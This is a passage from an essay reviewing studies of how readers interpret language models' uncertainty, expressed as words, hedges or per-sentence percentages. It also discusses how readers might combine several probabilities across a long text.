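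A model and its reader may also attach different probabilities to the same word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers were usually close to the human averages but somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Some people took it to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50%.

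Readers may be less likely to overlook uncertainty expressed in words than in percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues modeled their questions and measures on an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in which a fictional search tool's answers expressed uncertainty in words. By Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Tao and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy. A hedge at the start of an answer is hard to overlook, which could explain why it had an effect that the percentages in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment didn't. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in other ways. In a long report, an opening hedge also wouldn't show which claims it applies to.

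The climate studies suggest using a word and a number together, for example "probably (80%)". Someone who skims can understand the word, and the number limits how much readers' interpretations vary. It's still unclear whether readers would tolerate this after every sentence of a long text.

### Ten percentages on a page

None of these experiments gave readers a long text with a percentage after each claim, so the evidence on how people handle many figures is indirect. The study by Mei and colleagues, which tested sentence labels, suggests that people vary widely. Participants given these labels inspected about 12 items on average. The standard deviation was almost 10, compared with just over 2 for U-Lens, so some must have inspected far more of the text than others. Participants complained that the labels flagged too many sentences and that they had to decide for themselves where to start.

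In the interviews that led to U-Lens, readers asked for fewer marks. One suggested marking only the parts with confidence below 30% or 40%. That would make the page easier to read, but it would hide every figure in the Ravnskog biography, including those on the two false sentences. A fixed cutoff works only if the model's figures span the whole scale, and many models rarely give one below 80%.

Readers could also merge the figures into one impression of the whole text. An experiment could test this by shuffling the percentages among the sentences, which leaves their average unchanged. If readers use each figure, the shuffle will change which claims they check; otherwise it won't. Raising all the figures by ten points would then distinguish readers who average them from readers who ignore them, because only those who average them would trust the text more.

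Precise numbers might also make a text look better researched than it is. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. But in the experiment, percentages lowered trust slightly compared with labels, so there was no sign that they gave a single answer extra authority. The experiment used only 85% and 30%, and readers might assume that a figure such as 83% was calculated, but not a round number. A page full of figures might also impress readers, as longer explanations do, even if one figure doesn't.

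Combining figures is probably harder than reading them. Suppose a curator writes a museum label saying that Ravnskog opened a workshop with her brother in Riga in 1912, that it made charts for fishing fleets, and that she won a gold medal. Each claim has a probability of 80% in the biography. A curator who averages the figures will think the label has an 80% chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

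The experiments didn't test whether readers can combine several probabilities. In the medical study, the diagram already showed a combined figure for the central claim, and Band and colleagues had readers forecast the answer to one question from one paragraph. People make mistakes even with two events, as in the Linda problem, so it would be surprising if they combined ten correctly.

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct arithmetic. Someone who multiplies all ten figures in the biography gets 7% and may decide that the text is worthless, although it should contain only about two errors. Software could add up the chances of error and print "about two of these ten sentences are probably wrong" above the text. Readers would then know how many errors to expect and could use the separate figures to look for them.
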